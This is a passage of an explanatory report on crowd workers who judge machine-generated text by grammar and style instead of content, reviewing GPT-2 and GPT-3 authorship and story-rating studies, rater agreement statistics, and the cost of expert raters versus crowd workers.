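# Crowd evaluators who judge generated text by its surface form instead of its content

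## How people are asked to rate generated text

In human evaluation, people read machine-written text and judge how good it is. Researchers use these judgments to compare language models, the programs that generate such text, and developers use them to train the models. Crowd workers, who take on small paid tasks through an online platform, do much of the reading, usually without training for the task. Several studies have found that these raters often respond to a text's form (grammar, spelling, style, tone and format) and miss problems in its content (facts, logic, consistency and relevance to the request). Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much it matters.

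A paragraph about an Apple car shows how raters might miss errors in fluent text. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, gave an opening sentence about the long-rumored car to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The continuation read like a technology column. It cited the Financial Times on Apple's talks with contract manufacturers, then listed the company's preparations: hiring 1,200 engineers, building a test track for CarPlay, developing a Lincoln Navigator, and poaching the head of product design from Burberry. Apart from a garbled last line, the sentences are grammatical and the tone is right. But the Lincoln Navigator is another company's car and already exists. CarPlay is dashboard software and has no use for a test track. Burberry is a fashion house, an odd place to look for someone to lead the integration of software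 and hardware. A reader who considers each item will notice these errors, but one who has four more passages to read, and is paid the same either way, may well miss them.

### Running a task on a crowd platform

Amazon Mechanical Turk has been used in language research the longest; Prolific, Appen and Upwork offer similar access to workers. A researcher posts a task with instructions, a price and conditions on who may accept it. Workers who meet the conditions complete the task, and the researcher approves or rejects their answers.

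In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether crowd workers could tell GPT-3's writing from a person's. They followed what was then common practice on Mechanical Turk and admitted only workers in the United States who had completed more than 1,000 tasks, with over 95% of their past work accepted. Each worker read five passages of at least 100 words, rated each one, explained each rating in writing, and earned $1.25. The researchers based this payment on a rate of about $10 an hour, which works out to seven and a half minutes for the whole task, or 90 seconds to read, rate and explain each passage.

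Filters of this kind exclude workers whose earlier work other researchers rejected, but they don't measure whether someone can spot a false claim in a news story. Checks after the fact have a similar limit. Across their experiments, Clark and colleagues excluded 445 people, or 18.6%, because their explanations copied the passage, contradicted the rating, ignored the instructions or were too short or vague to interpret. This catches workers who are not trying, but someone who skims all five passages and writes a sensible remark about punctuation still gets through.

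Researchers can set a harder entrance test if they are willing to pay for it. Dou and colleagues paid each worker $40 to take a training course with graded exercises, quizzes, and a full practice paragraph at the end. They admitted those who scored at least 90 out of 100 and paid them $3.50 per paragraph. So two papers can both report results from "Mechanical Turk workers" whose preparation was very different.

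### What the rater does

The most common format is the Likert rating, a score on a short numbered scale, usually 1 to 5. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) cites a review that found Likert ratings in 82 of 147 studies. Some researchers ask for separate scores on named qualities such as grammar or coherence. Others ask for an overall rating, which is one score or choice for the whole text, and leave the criteria to the rater. Either way, the rating depends on the rater's calibration, their sense of what a high or low score should mean, which comes from the texts they have seen before.

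Raters can still disagree often when they have detailed instructions. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), fifteen native Korean speakers (ten hired experts and five of the paper's authors) scored model answers from 1 to 5. They had half an hour of training, a scoring guide and a sample answer worth a 5. Two raters scored each answer. They gave the same score only 52.2% of the time and differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time. Agreement was highest on the worst answers and fell steadily toward the best ones, which is a problem when comparing models that are all fairly good.

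In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two texts written for the same request and picks the better one, without having to decide what a score of 3 means. Gehrmann and colleagues cite earlier work by Belz and Kow, who found rating scales unintuitive and prone to low agreement, and who thought preferences eased both problems to some extent. But a preference is only relative, so one text is chosen even when both are bad, and the choice alone doesn't show why the rater made it.

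In an authorship judgment, the rater guesses whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Clark and colleagues offered four options, from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", and then asked raters either why they chose their answer or what would make the text seem more human. This format measures how closely the text resembles human writing. It is at best an indirect test of quality, because a passage can seem human-written and still be false.

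In error marking, the rater highlights the text that is wrong and picks a type of error from a list. The highlighted text with its label is called an error span. In the version that Dou and colleagues designed, the rater also grades the error's severity and explains the problem. Raters can give a score, a preference or an authorship guess based on a general impression of the page, but to mark an error span they have to identify particular words.

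### Form, content and two kinds of truth

Research on this topic repeatedly distinguishes form from content. Clark and colleagues defined the two by sorting the reasons their raters wrote down. One rater wanted more punctuation, which is a comment on form. Another objected to a recipe that called for baking in a preheated oven "on top of the stove", which is a comment on content, since the sentence is grammatical but the instruction is impossible. They counted factuality, consistency, common sense and coherence as content. The two categories overlap somewhat. For example, they counted "level of detail" as form, though a missing detail can equally be a gap in what a text says.

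Factuality and faithfulness are two properties of content that are easy to confuse. A text is factual if it is true of the world. Dou and colleagues trained their workers with a sentence about "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau", which is not factual. A text is faithful if it agrees with the source or request it was given. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an unfaithful summary from a 2020 study by Maynez and colleagues. The article mentioned a former London mayoral candidate, and the summary called that person a former London mayor.

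A summary can be factual without being faithful to its source, for example when it adds a true fact missing from the article. It can also be faithful but false, if it repeats a mistake in the article. To check faithfulness, a rater must read the source alongside the text. To check factuality, the rater must already know the answer or look it up. A rater given 90 seconds per passage has little time for either check.

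### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually give the same text to several raters and report how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead. If two raters each call 95% of texts acceptable at random, they will agree on about 90.5% of the texts (0.95 × 0.95 plus 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. Artstein and Poesio used the same arithmetic in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008) to argue that agreement figures should be corrected for chance.

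Krippendorff's alpha is the correction that appears most often in this report's subject. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement that the raters actually show and Dₑ is the disagreement one would expect if chance had handed out their answers. Perfect agreement gives 1. Answers that match no better than chance give 0. Here is an invented case with three raters and five paragraphs:

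| Paragraph | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | good | good | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | good | good | good | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | good | good | poor | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | poor | poor | poor | 0 of 3 |
| 5 | poor | poor | poor | 0 of 3 |

Three raters make three pairs of answers per paragraph, or fifteen pairs in all. Two of these pairs disagree, so Dₒ = 2/15, or about 0.13. To find Dₑ, we pair each of the fifteen answers with every other, regardless of paragraph, which makes 105 pairs. Eight answers are "good" and seven are "poor", so 8 × 7 = 56 pairs mismatch, and Dₑ = 56/105, or about 0.53. Alpha is then 1 − 0.13/0.53, or 0.75. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, would call that "substantial" agreement, but a stricter convention in the social sciences requires 0.8 before anyone relies on the data.

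For numbered scales, the formula stays the same, but larger disagreements count more. The usual version for evenly spaced scores squares the difference between two ratings, so ratings of 4 and 5 add 1 to the disagreement, and ratings of 1 and 5 add 16.

Alpha is hard to interpret when one label is rare. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four sets of texts in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Raters agreed more than 85% of the time, yet alpha was below 0.45. Dou and colleagues, by contrast, warn that their alpha for arithmetic mistakes may be deceptively high, because 99% of the text had no such mark. They calculated alpha for each paragraph and averaged the results, so paragraphs where nobody marked anything presumably counted as perfect agreement.

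More seriously, agreement doesn't show whether raters measured the right thing. Suppose paragraphs 1 and 2 in the table are polished prose built on false claims, and 4 and 5 are accurate but full of spelling mistakes. Alpha is still 0.75, but the raters have consistently measured spelling, and a researcher who wanted to know about accuracy has learned almost nothing. Measurement theory separates reliability (whether a repeated measurement would give the same result) from validity (whether it measures the right thing). *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) argues that treating agreement as evidence of validity is a mistake, since raters can share a flawed assumption or misread vague instructions in the same way. Artstein and Poesio had made the point earlier with the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong.

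Low agreement is also ambiguous. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes that it can come from loose instructions, too little training, or a question on which reasonable people differ. The last is a real possibility with pairwise preferences, and Harvey and colleagues caution that agreement may not mean much in that setting.

### Why fluency stopped being a guide

Judging by form used to be a reasonable shortcut because older systems made grammatical mistakes, and a garbled sentence cannot convey much correct information. Gehrmann and colleagues describe Graham's 2015 analysis of human scores for summaries from a 2004 evaluation. Language quality and coverage of the source barely correlated, but a summary needed good language to reach high coverage. Bad prose was therefore a reason to expect bad content, although good prose was only weak evidence that the content was good. This limitation mattered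 less when systems seldom wrote well.

GPT-3 routinely wrote fluent text. Its remaining mistakes were more often false statements, contradictions or departures from the prompt, which take careful reading to find. Clark and colleagues point out that fluency is the easiest quality to assess, because a rater can judge it without following the passage's meaning, and that small-batch crowd work rewards speed. Raters could therefore keep judging text by its fluency after fluency had stopped being a reliable sign of quality. Gehrmann and colleagues conclude that researchers overestimate their models when evaluations measure gains in fluency but miss faults in content.

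Developers also use ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect human judgments, usually pairwise preferences, and train a separate reward model to predict them. They then adjust the text-generating model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher, so a habit shared by many raters, good or bad, can influence what the model writes.

Researchers disagree about what to do when crowd evaluators judge text by its surface form. Some think the problem is untrained raters and would use experts instead. Others blame the task, and expect crowd workers to find content errors if asked to look for specific ones. Some critics say that human evaluation, as usually designed and reported, is unsound whoever does the rating. Defenders of crowd preferences reply that the judgments are noisy but usable as they are.

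## The case against untrained raters: the GPT-3 authorship study

Much of the case against untrained raters rests on a paper by Clark and colleagues, which won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2021 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They first tested whether crowd workers could tell machine-written passages from human ones, and examined what the workers based their judgments on. They then gave new workers a few minutes of training and repeated the task.

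### The passages

Clark and colleagues chose three kinds of text that give the writer different amounts of freedom. Stories gave the most. The human ones came from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, and all began "Once upon a time". News articles gave less, because the headline and first sentence fix the subject. They took these from 15 local American newspapers. Recipes gave the least, since a recipe has to use the listed ingredients and produce the dish in the title.

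For each kind of text, the researchers collected 50 human-written passages, then generated 50 with GPT-3 and 50 with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-3's 2019 predecessor. For each generated passage, they gave the model three human-written examples of the same kind, then an opening to continue. They cut every passage at the end of a sentence, shortly after its hundredth word.

Each worker judged one kind of text, with some passages written by people and the rest by a single model. Each of the six combinations of text type and model had 130 workers, for a total of 780 workers and 3,900 judgments. The authors then merged the four-point scale into two answers, "human" and "machine". The two sources were equally likely, so random guessing would be right half the time.

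### Chance accuracy and a lean toward "human"

Workers correctly identified whether a person or a machine wrote a passage 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2. With GPT-3, their accuracy was 49.9%, about the rate expected from random guessing.

| Text | Accuracy, GPT-2 | Accuracy, GPT-3 | GPT-3 passages caught | "Human" guesses, GPT-3 task | Alpha, GPT-3 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% | 36% | 62% | 0.03 |
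| News | 57% | 51% | 37% | 66% | 0.05 |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% | 34% | 66% | 0.00 |

Accuracy fell most from GPT-2 to GPT-3 on stories. Agreement among workers was close to zero in every domain for GPT-3 and hardly better for GPT-2, where alpha never rose above 0.10. Workers didn't seem to notice that the task had become harder, since they chose one of the two "definitely" answers about half the time for either model.

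The column of "human" guesses matters because accuracy alone hides it. Take the GPT-3 stories. The 130 workers made 650 judgments, and if half of those concerned GPT-3 stories, the published percentages give roughly these counts:

| | Called "human" | Called "machine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 stories | 208 | 117 | 325 |
| Human stories | 196 | 129 | 325 |
| Total | 404 | 246 | 650 |

Workers correctly identified 117 GPT-3 stories as machine-written and 196 human stories as human-written, or 313 out of 650 (48%). They called 64% of GPT-3's stories human, but only 60% of the stories that people wrote.

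This row shows two failures. Workers leaned toward answering "human", so they identified 36% of the GPT-3 stories instead of half. They also couldn't tell the GPT-3 stories from the human ones, which lowered their scores much more. Someone with the same lean who otherwise sorted the stories perfectly would have scored 88%.

### What the workers said they looked at

Clark and colleagues randomly sampled 150 explanations from the workers who had read GPT-3 passages, and two of the authors labeled each one. An explanation could receive several labels. Of all the labels, 47% concerned form, 25% concerned content, and 28% concerned beliefs about what machines can and can't write. Spelling, grammar or punctuation came up in 45 of the 150 explanations, and style or tone in 24.

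Workers used the same features to reach opposite verdicts. One expected bad grammar from an AI, while another took a missing Oxford comma as a sign of a human writer, because "A computer would know better." Workers also cited formality and clarity as evidence for both human and machine authorship.

Many of the workers' beliefs about machines were out of date. One worker judged a passage human because it talked about love. GPT-3 wrote a story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and a worker thought a machine wouldn't understand that wish. Clark and colleagues think such assumptions misled many workers. If you expect a machine to be clumsy and cold, anything fluent or tender looks human, which would also explain why workers leaned toward judging text human.

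The split between 47% and 25% is less clear-cut than it looks, though. The study classified repetition as form, so a worker who noticed that a story kept repeating itself was counted as judging form. Yet repetition was one of the better clues to GPT-3's writing, and workers were later told to look for it.

The wording of the question may have mattered too. Only workers who answered "definitely human-written" had to give a reason. The others had to suggest edits, and it is easier to suggest a change in punctuation than to correct a fact. The explanations are good evidence that workers were thinking about form, but weaker evidence of how much it influenced their guesses.

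### Three short trainings

If the workers had the wrong idea of what to look for, a short training might correct it. Clark and colleagues repeated the GPT-3 task with 1,170 new workers, who each received one of three trainings first.

In the first training method, workers received instructions to watch for repetition and factual mistakes, with a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. In the second, they guessed the source of each of three practice passages, then saw the right answer with a short explanation. In the third, they saw the same passages, each paired with one from the other source that had the same opening, and chose which of the two came from the machine. The researchers raised the pay to cover the extra reading.

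| Training | Pay | Overall accuracy | Stories | News | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.25 | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% |
| Instructions | $1.25 | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| Examples | $1.75 | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% |
| Comparison | $2.25 | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% |

Only the examples produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy overall, and the gain wasn't significant for any one kind of text. Workers' confidence rose more than their accuracy, and after the examples they gave "definitely" answers about 65% of the time.

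In explanations from workers who had seen the examples, content accounted for 50% of the labels, twice the earlier share, and form fell to 33%. These workers still guessed wrong 45% of the time.

One possibility is that the workers turned to content and still missed the problems. Another is that 100-word passages offered few problems to find. A third is that the workers had picked up a way of talking from the practice round, which included the explanation that the machine's story "doesn't seem to go anywhere". The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, which have quite different implications for whether training is worth paying for.

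The authors also tried a fourth training, but it failed. They asked workers to rewrite generated passages to make them more human. Fewer than 30% stayed with the task, and the authors had to reject more than half of the work.

Steady feedback can train raters better than three examples can, at least in some settings. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Participants who were told after each pair whether they were right averaged 65.1% accuracy and improved as they went along. Those without feedback averaged 55.4% and did worst when they felt most certain.

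Participants without feedback seem to have assumed that the more readable text was the human one. Their odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times higher when they found the human passage easier to read. With feedback, the factor fell to about 3.4. The feedback evidently weakened this bad assumption, but Milička and colleagues gave no explanations with it, so participants may have learned to judge style better rather than to pay closer attention to meaning.

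### Earlier and later detection studies

Untrained workers had already failed this kind of test with a weaker model. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 Large, a smaller model from the same family as the one Clark and colleagues tested. Mechanical Turk workers were about 50% accurate even on the longest excerpts, and more than 70% of their "definitely" votes were for "human".

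The researchers then walked a group of university students through ten examples and gave them the same task. The students reached 71.4% on the longest excerpts, and their "definitely" votes split almost evenly. Training may not explain the students' whole advantage, because they probably differed from the workers in other ways. Ippolito and colleagues had hidden test questions in the task that stated which answer to select. The workers got 83% of these right and the students 91.8%, so some of the workers weren't reading. Accuracy also varied among the trained students, from 58% to 85% for the nine who judged more than 30 excerpts each.

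Inattention is a less likely explanation for the results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3. The researchers recruited participants through Positly, which lists reliable Mechanical Turk workers, and paid them $12 for a task expected to take an hour. Each participant judged 25 news articles of about 200 words. Accuracy was 86% on articles from a deliberately bad model, 76% on the smallest version of GPT-3, and 52% on the full version. Participants were clearly making some effort, given their high accuracy on the bad model. They also spent longer on articles from the larger models. In a test of other participants with articles of about 500 words, accuracy was 88% for the bad model and again 52% for the full GPT-3.

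Clark and colleagues warn that the set-ups, texts and participants differ too much for these figures to show a trend. Their own workers scored 57.9% on GPT-2 XL, while Ippolito and colleagues' workers scored about 50% on the smaller GPT-2 Large. This gap is more likely to come from how the researchers produced the texts than from the larger model being easier to catch. Clark and colleagues gave GPT-2 three examples to imitate, which they admit isn't how people normally used it. Ippolito and colleagues had their model continue from a single word of web text.

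The rule for picking each next word also affects raters' accuracy. The students' accuracy was 64% when the model could choose only from the 40 most likely words, and 77% under a looser rule. Brown and colleagues let participants answer "I don't know" and left those answers out of the score, but Clark and colleagues didn't offer that option. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 within Clark and colleagues' study is much safer than comparing results across studies, because the task and the type of worker stayed the same.

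Later results vary just as much with the set-up. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and found that they couldn't reliably tell human writing from that of six language models, some of them small. People who reported more expertise in the subject did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.35). *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* reports 76% accuracy for answers to open survey questions. In that study, the odds of a correct guess fell by 6.1% with every additional word, the reverse of what Ippolito and colleagues had found. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that such people can detect generated text accurately.

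Professional knowledge of a subject doesn't guarantee that a rater can recognize AI-written text about it. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) lists a study in which 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. In another, spine surgeons couldn't tell whether a person or an AI had written a personal statement for a fellowship. Replacing crowd workers with specialists therefore won't necessarily improve detection.

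### From authorship to quality

Brown and colleagues used authorship judgments to measure quality, reasoning that a language model learns to match human writing, so it is doing well if people can't tell the two apart. They read their raters' 52% accuracy as a sign of GPT-3's quality. Clark and colleagues got nearly the same number and partly agreed, but they also took it as a warning about the raters. A score of 50% can mean that the texts are equally good or that the raters can't see the difference, and neither study had an independent measure of quality to decide between these explanations.

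Clark and colleagues took the human-written stories from social media without filtering for quality, and the human-written recipes from a collection that others had scraped from the web. The raters' failure to tell GPT-3's text from these passages therefore doesn't show that GPT-3 writes as well as good human writers.

No one counted the errors in the GPT-3 passages. Some of these hundred-word passages may have had no errors for a careful reader to catch. Experiments with known errors test raters more directly, and Dou and colleagues responded to the authorship studies by asking workers to mark the errors.

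A rater can also notice an error and still reasonably answer "human", because people make mistakes too. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the GPT-3 article that participants found hardest to identify, with 12% accuracy, was about a split in the United Methodist Church. It describes an earlier split in 1968, when a tenth of the members supposedly left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. That church actually merged with the Methodists that year. Most readers wouldn't know this, and the researchers had told participants not to look anything up. But even a church historian who spotted the mistake might have blamed a careless reporter.

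The gap between perceived authorship and quality is easier to see in poetry. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, found that readers called ChatGPT's poems human more often than they did the poems of famous poets. Readers also rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, which contributed to the mistake. Their guesses about authorship therefore followed their judgment of quality, but the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes that judgment in a reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

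In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) provide the most useful test of the inference from authorship to quality. They used short profiles of the kind people post on dating, freelance and home-rental sites, half of them generated by versions of GPT-2 or GPT-3 that they had trained on real profiles. Participants who guessed whether a person or an AI wrote each profile were right 50% to 52% of the time in the three main experiments. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor feedback after every answer made a difference, although feedback did in the Czech study.

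The researchers then asked 1,300 other crowd workers whether the text of the same profiles was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. These workers marked 13.6% of the AI profiles as nonsensical, against 9.6% of the human ones, and 12.7% as repetitive, against 7.1%. Jakesch and colleagues classified a profile as machine-written if at least one in three of its raters had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive. This simple rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for people who guessed the author directly.

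Crowd workers could therefore notice something about these texts that they missed when asked about authorship. The advantage is modest, and some of it may come from pooling, since the rule used answers from two or three workers per profile and each guess came from one person. Still, the advantage is hard to reconcile with the idea that untrained readers simply can't see problems of content, and the question they are asked also matters.

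Jakesch and colleagues also dealt with a weakness in Clark and colleagues' method: people often don't know why they made a judgment. They measured features of the profiles and checked which ones went with the guesses. Grammatical problems raised the odds that a participant would call a profile AI-written by about 5%, although profiles with such problems had 15% lower odds of coming from an AI. This supports Clark and colleagues, since readers used form and it misled them. Participants were right to use nonsense and repetition as clues too, but gave them too little weight. Repetition raised the odds of an "AI" guess by 8%, while it raised the odds that an AI had written the profile by 47%.

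Surface features can still be useful. In *A moral Turing test*, participants had a weak ability to recognize moral arguments written by a language model, and length, typos and the use of the first person all affected how often they did. Typos are a fair clue when people make them and models don't. But the value of such clues depends on the model and the writers, and a crowd worker has no way of knowing whether a clue that worked last year still works.

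The authorship study is therefore good evidence against using untrained guesses about authorship to rank fluent models. Its evidence against untrained ratings of quality is more indirect. Raters talked mostly about form and changed what they talked about after three examples, which is a reason to distrust their overall ratings, but the study never measured how many errors they missed.

### What Clark and colleagues recommended

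They recommended improving crowd evaluation rather than replacing it. Researchers who have to use small batches of crowd work should train the workers with examples, mainly to give them a realistic idea of what current models can write. They should also ask workers to explain their ratings, because workers may use different criteria than the researcher intended. And they should publish the instructions and training, which papers often leave out.

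Clark and colleagues thought longer projects with qualified, well-trained workers might do better, and also suggested using services that vet workers, such as Positly. The second suggestion is less convincing for this task, since Brown and colleagues' participants came from Positly and still scored 52%.

More broadly, they recommended that researchers stop asking people to judge isolated passages and give them a reason to care about what a text says. For example, a rater could decide whether advice would help the person who asked for it, or write a story with the model. They also liked a guessing game in which the player reads a passage one sentence at a time and tries to identify where a machine took over from the human writer. *Real or Fake Text?* (2022) later used this game for a large study of detection. The game makes people read closely, though they are still judging who wrote the text.

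Clark and colleagues tested experts only in a small pilot, in which 22 Mechanical Turk workers and 11 graduate students in language processing judged stories by people, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The workers mentioned grammar and spelling far more often than the students, who were more likely to bring up repetition, factual accuracy and common sense. The most accurate judges tended to mention repetition but not style.

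## The case for expert raters: crowd workers and teachers on the same stories

Clark and colleagues' pilot with students asked about authorship. In a larger study from the same year, *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked about quality. They had Mechanical Turk workers and English teachers score the same stories, some written by people and some by GPT-2. The researchers expected the human stories to score higher, so raters who saw no difference had probably missed something.

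### The stories and the scores

The researchers drew 200 prompts from a collection of story ideas posted on Reddit. For each prompt, they took one story written by a Reddit user and generated another with GPT-2 medium, which they had fine-tuned on stories from the same collection. They cut every story to at most 150 words, ending on a complete sentence.

Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence (how well the sentences fit together), relevance to the prompt, and likability. Grammar concerns form, coherence and relevance concern content, and likability could reflect either. Crowd workers earned $0.20 per story, and each could take part in only one of the crowd experiments.

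### What the usual filters achieve

The first experiments used only the human stories and varied the conditions for admitting workers. With no filter, the average coherence score was 3.92. When the researchers required an approval rate above 90%, at least 1,000 accepted tasks and residence in an English-speaking country, the average was 4.11. Krippendorff's alpha for coherence rose from 0.02 to 0.14, which is still very low.

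Location mattered more than a worker's record. Workers who had the same record but lived in countries where English isn't the main language gave the human stories only 3.45 for coherence. Workers in English-speaking countries later gave GPT-2's stories 3.82. Comparing those two scores without checking who the raters were would suggest that GPT-2 wrote more coherently than people.

The researchers then repeated the fully filtered task on two more days, with the same stories and new workers. Alpha for coherence was 0.14 on the first day, −0.03 on the second and 0.13 on the third. The average likability score rose from 3.37 to 3.73, then fell to 3.42. If two different models had scored 3.37 and 3.73, a researcher might well have reported an improvement.

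Many workers also submitted ratings too quickly to have read the stories. Mechanical Turk reports a working time for each task, but this can be too high because workers often accept several tasks at once and do them in turn while the clock runs on all of them. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between consecutive submissions. One worker had a reported average of 360 seconds per story but an actual median of 13 seconds, about a quarter of what the fastest teacher needed.

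They used a lenient cutoff, removing only workers whose median time was under 40 seconds. This eliminated about 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. Stricter admission rules (a 99% approval rate and 10,000 accepted tasks) hardly helped, since 35% of the ratings still failed the time check. Researchers rarely reject work, so nearly every worker has a high approval rate.

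On the second day, removing the fast workers raised the human stories' coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. Haste may therefore account for much of the difference between crowd workers' and teachers' ratings of good writing. Karpinska and colleagues didn't report the same correction for GPT-2's stories, so we can't tell whether the slower workers were also better at noticing bad writing.

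### The gap between human and GPT-2 stories

For the main comparison, one group of workers rated only GPT-2's stories, and the researchers compared these scores with the ones human stories had received on each of the three days. Another group saw the human story and the GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side and rated both. Three English teachers from the researchers' personal networks rated the human stories first and the GPT-2 stories a week later, without knowing that a machine had written the second set. Three certified teachers hired through Upwork then did the same task.

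The table shows how much higher the human stories scored. The statistically significant gaps are those of 0.2 or more.

| Raters | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, separately (day 1) | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Crowd, separately (day 2) | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Crowd, separately (day 3) | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Crowd, side by side | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
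| Teachers, separately | −0.06 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
| Upwork teachers, separately | 0.03 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

(The paper gives two sets of averages for the Upwork teachers. The other set puts the gaps at 1.23 for relevance and 0.34 for likability.)

No group saw a meaningful difference in grammar, so the two sets of stories differed mostly in content. The teachers saw that difference clearly. The crowd workers who rated separately saw some of it, so the paper's claim that they failed to distinguish the two sets is a little too strong. They rated the human stories higher for coherence on two of the three days, and for relevance also on two of the three. But the differences were small, and different ones appeared on different days. These differences may also be less certain than the statistical tests indicate, because a few very productive workers supplied more than half of the ratings.

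In their discussion, Karpinska and colleagues mistakenly compare the teachers' scores for GPT-2's stories with the crowd's scores for human stories, which exaggerates how harsh the teachers were. Their table of averages shows that the teachers and the crowd gave GPT-2 nearly the same score for coherence, 3.73 and 3.82. The teachers' larger coherence gap between human and GPT-2 stories came mainly from their higher scores for the human stories. For relevance, however, the teachers gave GPT-2 2.54 and the crowd gave it 3.44, so the crowd was either missing or forgiving stories that had wandered away from their prompts.

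When workers saw both stories together, they were much less forgiving, and GPT-2's relevance score dropped to 2.70. The gaps between their scores for the human and GPT-2 stories on coherence, relevance and likability were each about two thirds as large as the teachers'. These workers had no more training than the others, so many untrained people can evidently recognize a story that ignores its prompt when they can compare it with one that follows it. Karpinska and colleagues attribute this to calibration, since a worker who sees only incoherent stories may start to grade generously. However, the method requires a human-written text for every prompt, and showing two texts together may exaggerate the difference between them.

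### Expertise or calibration?

The comparison between teachers and separate crowds has a serious confound. The same three teachers rated both sets, so they had read 200 human stories by the time they reached GPT-2's. Each crowd condition used new workers, most of whom rated only one or two stories. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to calibrate their scores, and had to recalibrate when the second set turned out to be much worse. They would have preferred to see the two kinds together. Their advantage therefore reflects both professional training and extensive practice on this task, and the side-by-side result suggests that the practice mattered a lot.

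A cleaner test would give new teachers only the GPT-2 stories, or have the same crowd workers rate all 400. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) generated new stories by the same method and hired three more teachers on Upwork, who read the GPT-2 stories before the human ones. The teachers still rated the human stories higher, by 1.10 on coherence and 0.97 on relevance. The order of the two sets therefore doesn't explain the teachers' preference, but these teachers also rated both sets, so the confound remains.

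Neither study independently counted the stories' faults, so the teachers' scores are both the result and the main evidence that the human stories were better.

### The teachers' own difficulties

The teachers found GPT-2's stories hard to judge. When the raters moved to these stories, the teachers' average time per story rose from 69.8 to 87.3 seconds, while the crowd workers' average fell. Coherence was the hardest quality for the teachers to rate. They assumed that a person had written the stories and spent time trying to work out what the author meant by strange passages. Relevance was the easiest, since many stories strayed from the prompt almost immediately.

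The teachers didn't agree with each other much either. Alpha was 0.54 for the relevance of GPT-2's stories, but only 0.17 for their coherence. It was 0.14 for the coherence of the human stories, the same as the crowd workers' on their first day. Among the Upwork teachers, alpha for the coherence of GPT-2's stories was just 0.06. The teachers' averages over 200 stories reliably distinguished human stories from GPT-2's, but one teacher's score for one story is weak evidence about that story.

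Two of the teachers later rated the stories behind 60 of their worst disagreements again, without seeing their old scores, and then met to discuss them. About a fifth of the disagreements were simple lapses. Others came from gaps in general knowledge or from questions the instructions hadn't settled, such as whether slang that suits a story counts as bad grammar. After discussion, the teachers reached a consensus on 80% of the stories, and the remaining disputes were about how strict to be. People can also agree because one of them gives way, so the 80% doesn't show that the final scores were more accurate.

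### What teachers cost

Karpinska and colleagues recommend expert raters whenever possible, partly because the price difference is small. Three ratings for each of 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with teachers the researchers knew, and $262.50 with teachers hired through Upwork. If 42% of the crowd's ratings are discarded, and the same share of their replacements, a full set of usable crowd ratings costs about $248, which is more than the ratings from the teachers the researchers knew.

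Workers earned $0.35 for rating a pair of stories side by side, compared with $0.40 for rating two separately. For a researcher who already has human-written texts, the side-by-side task recovers much of the gap between teachers' ratings of human-written and generated stories, for less money. When experts aren't available, the paper recommends this task, along with filtering by real working time, a cap on how many items one worker can rate, a language test and practice items.

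### Experts and crowds on empathy

GPT-2 often lost track of its prompt, but newer models seldom do, so it matters whether the difference between crowds and experts persists on subtler material. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. People wrote the replies, so the study is evidence about raters rather than about machine-written text. Three communication experts answered the same questions as crowd workers, covering 21 components of empathy, such as whether the reply validated the other person's emotions.

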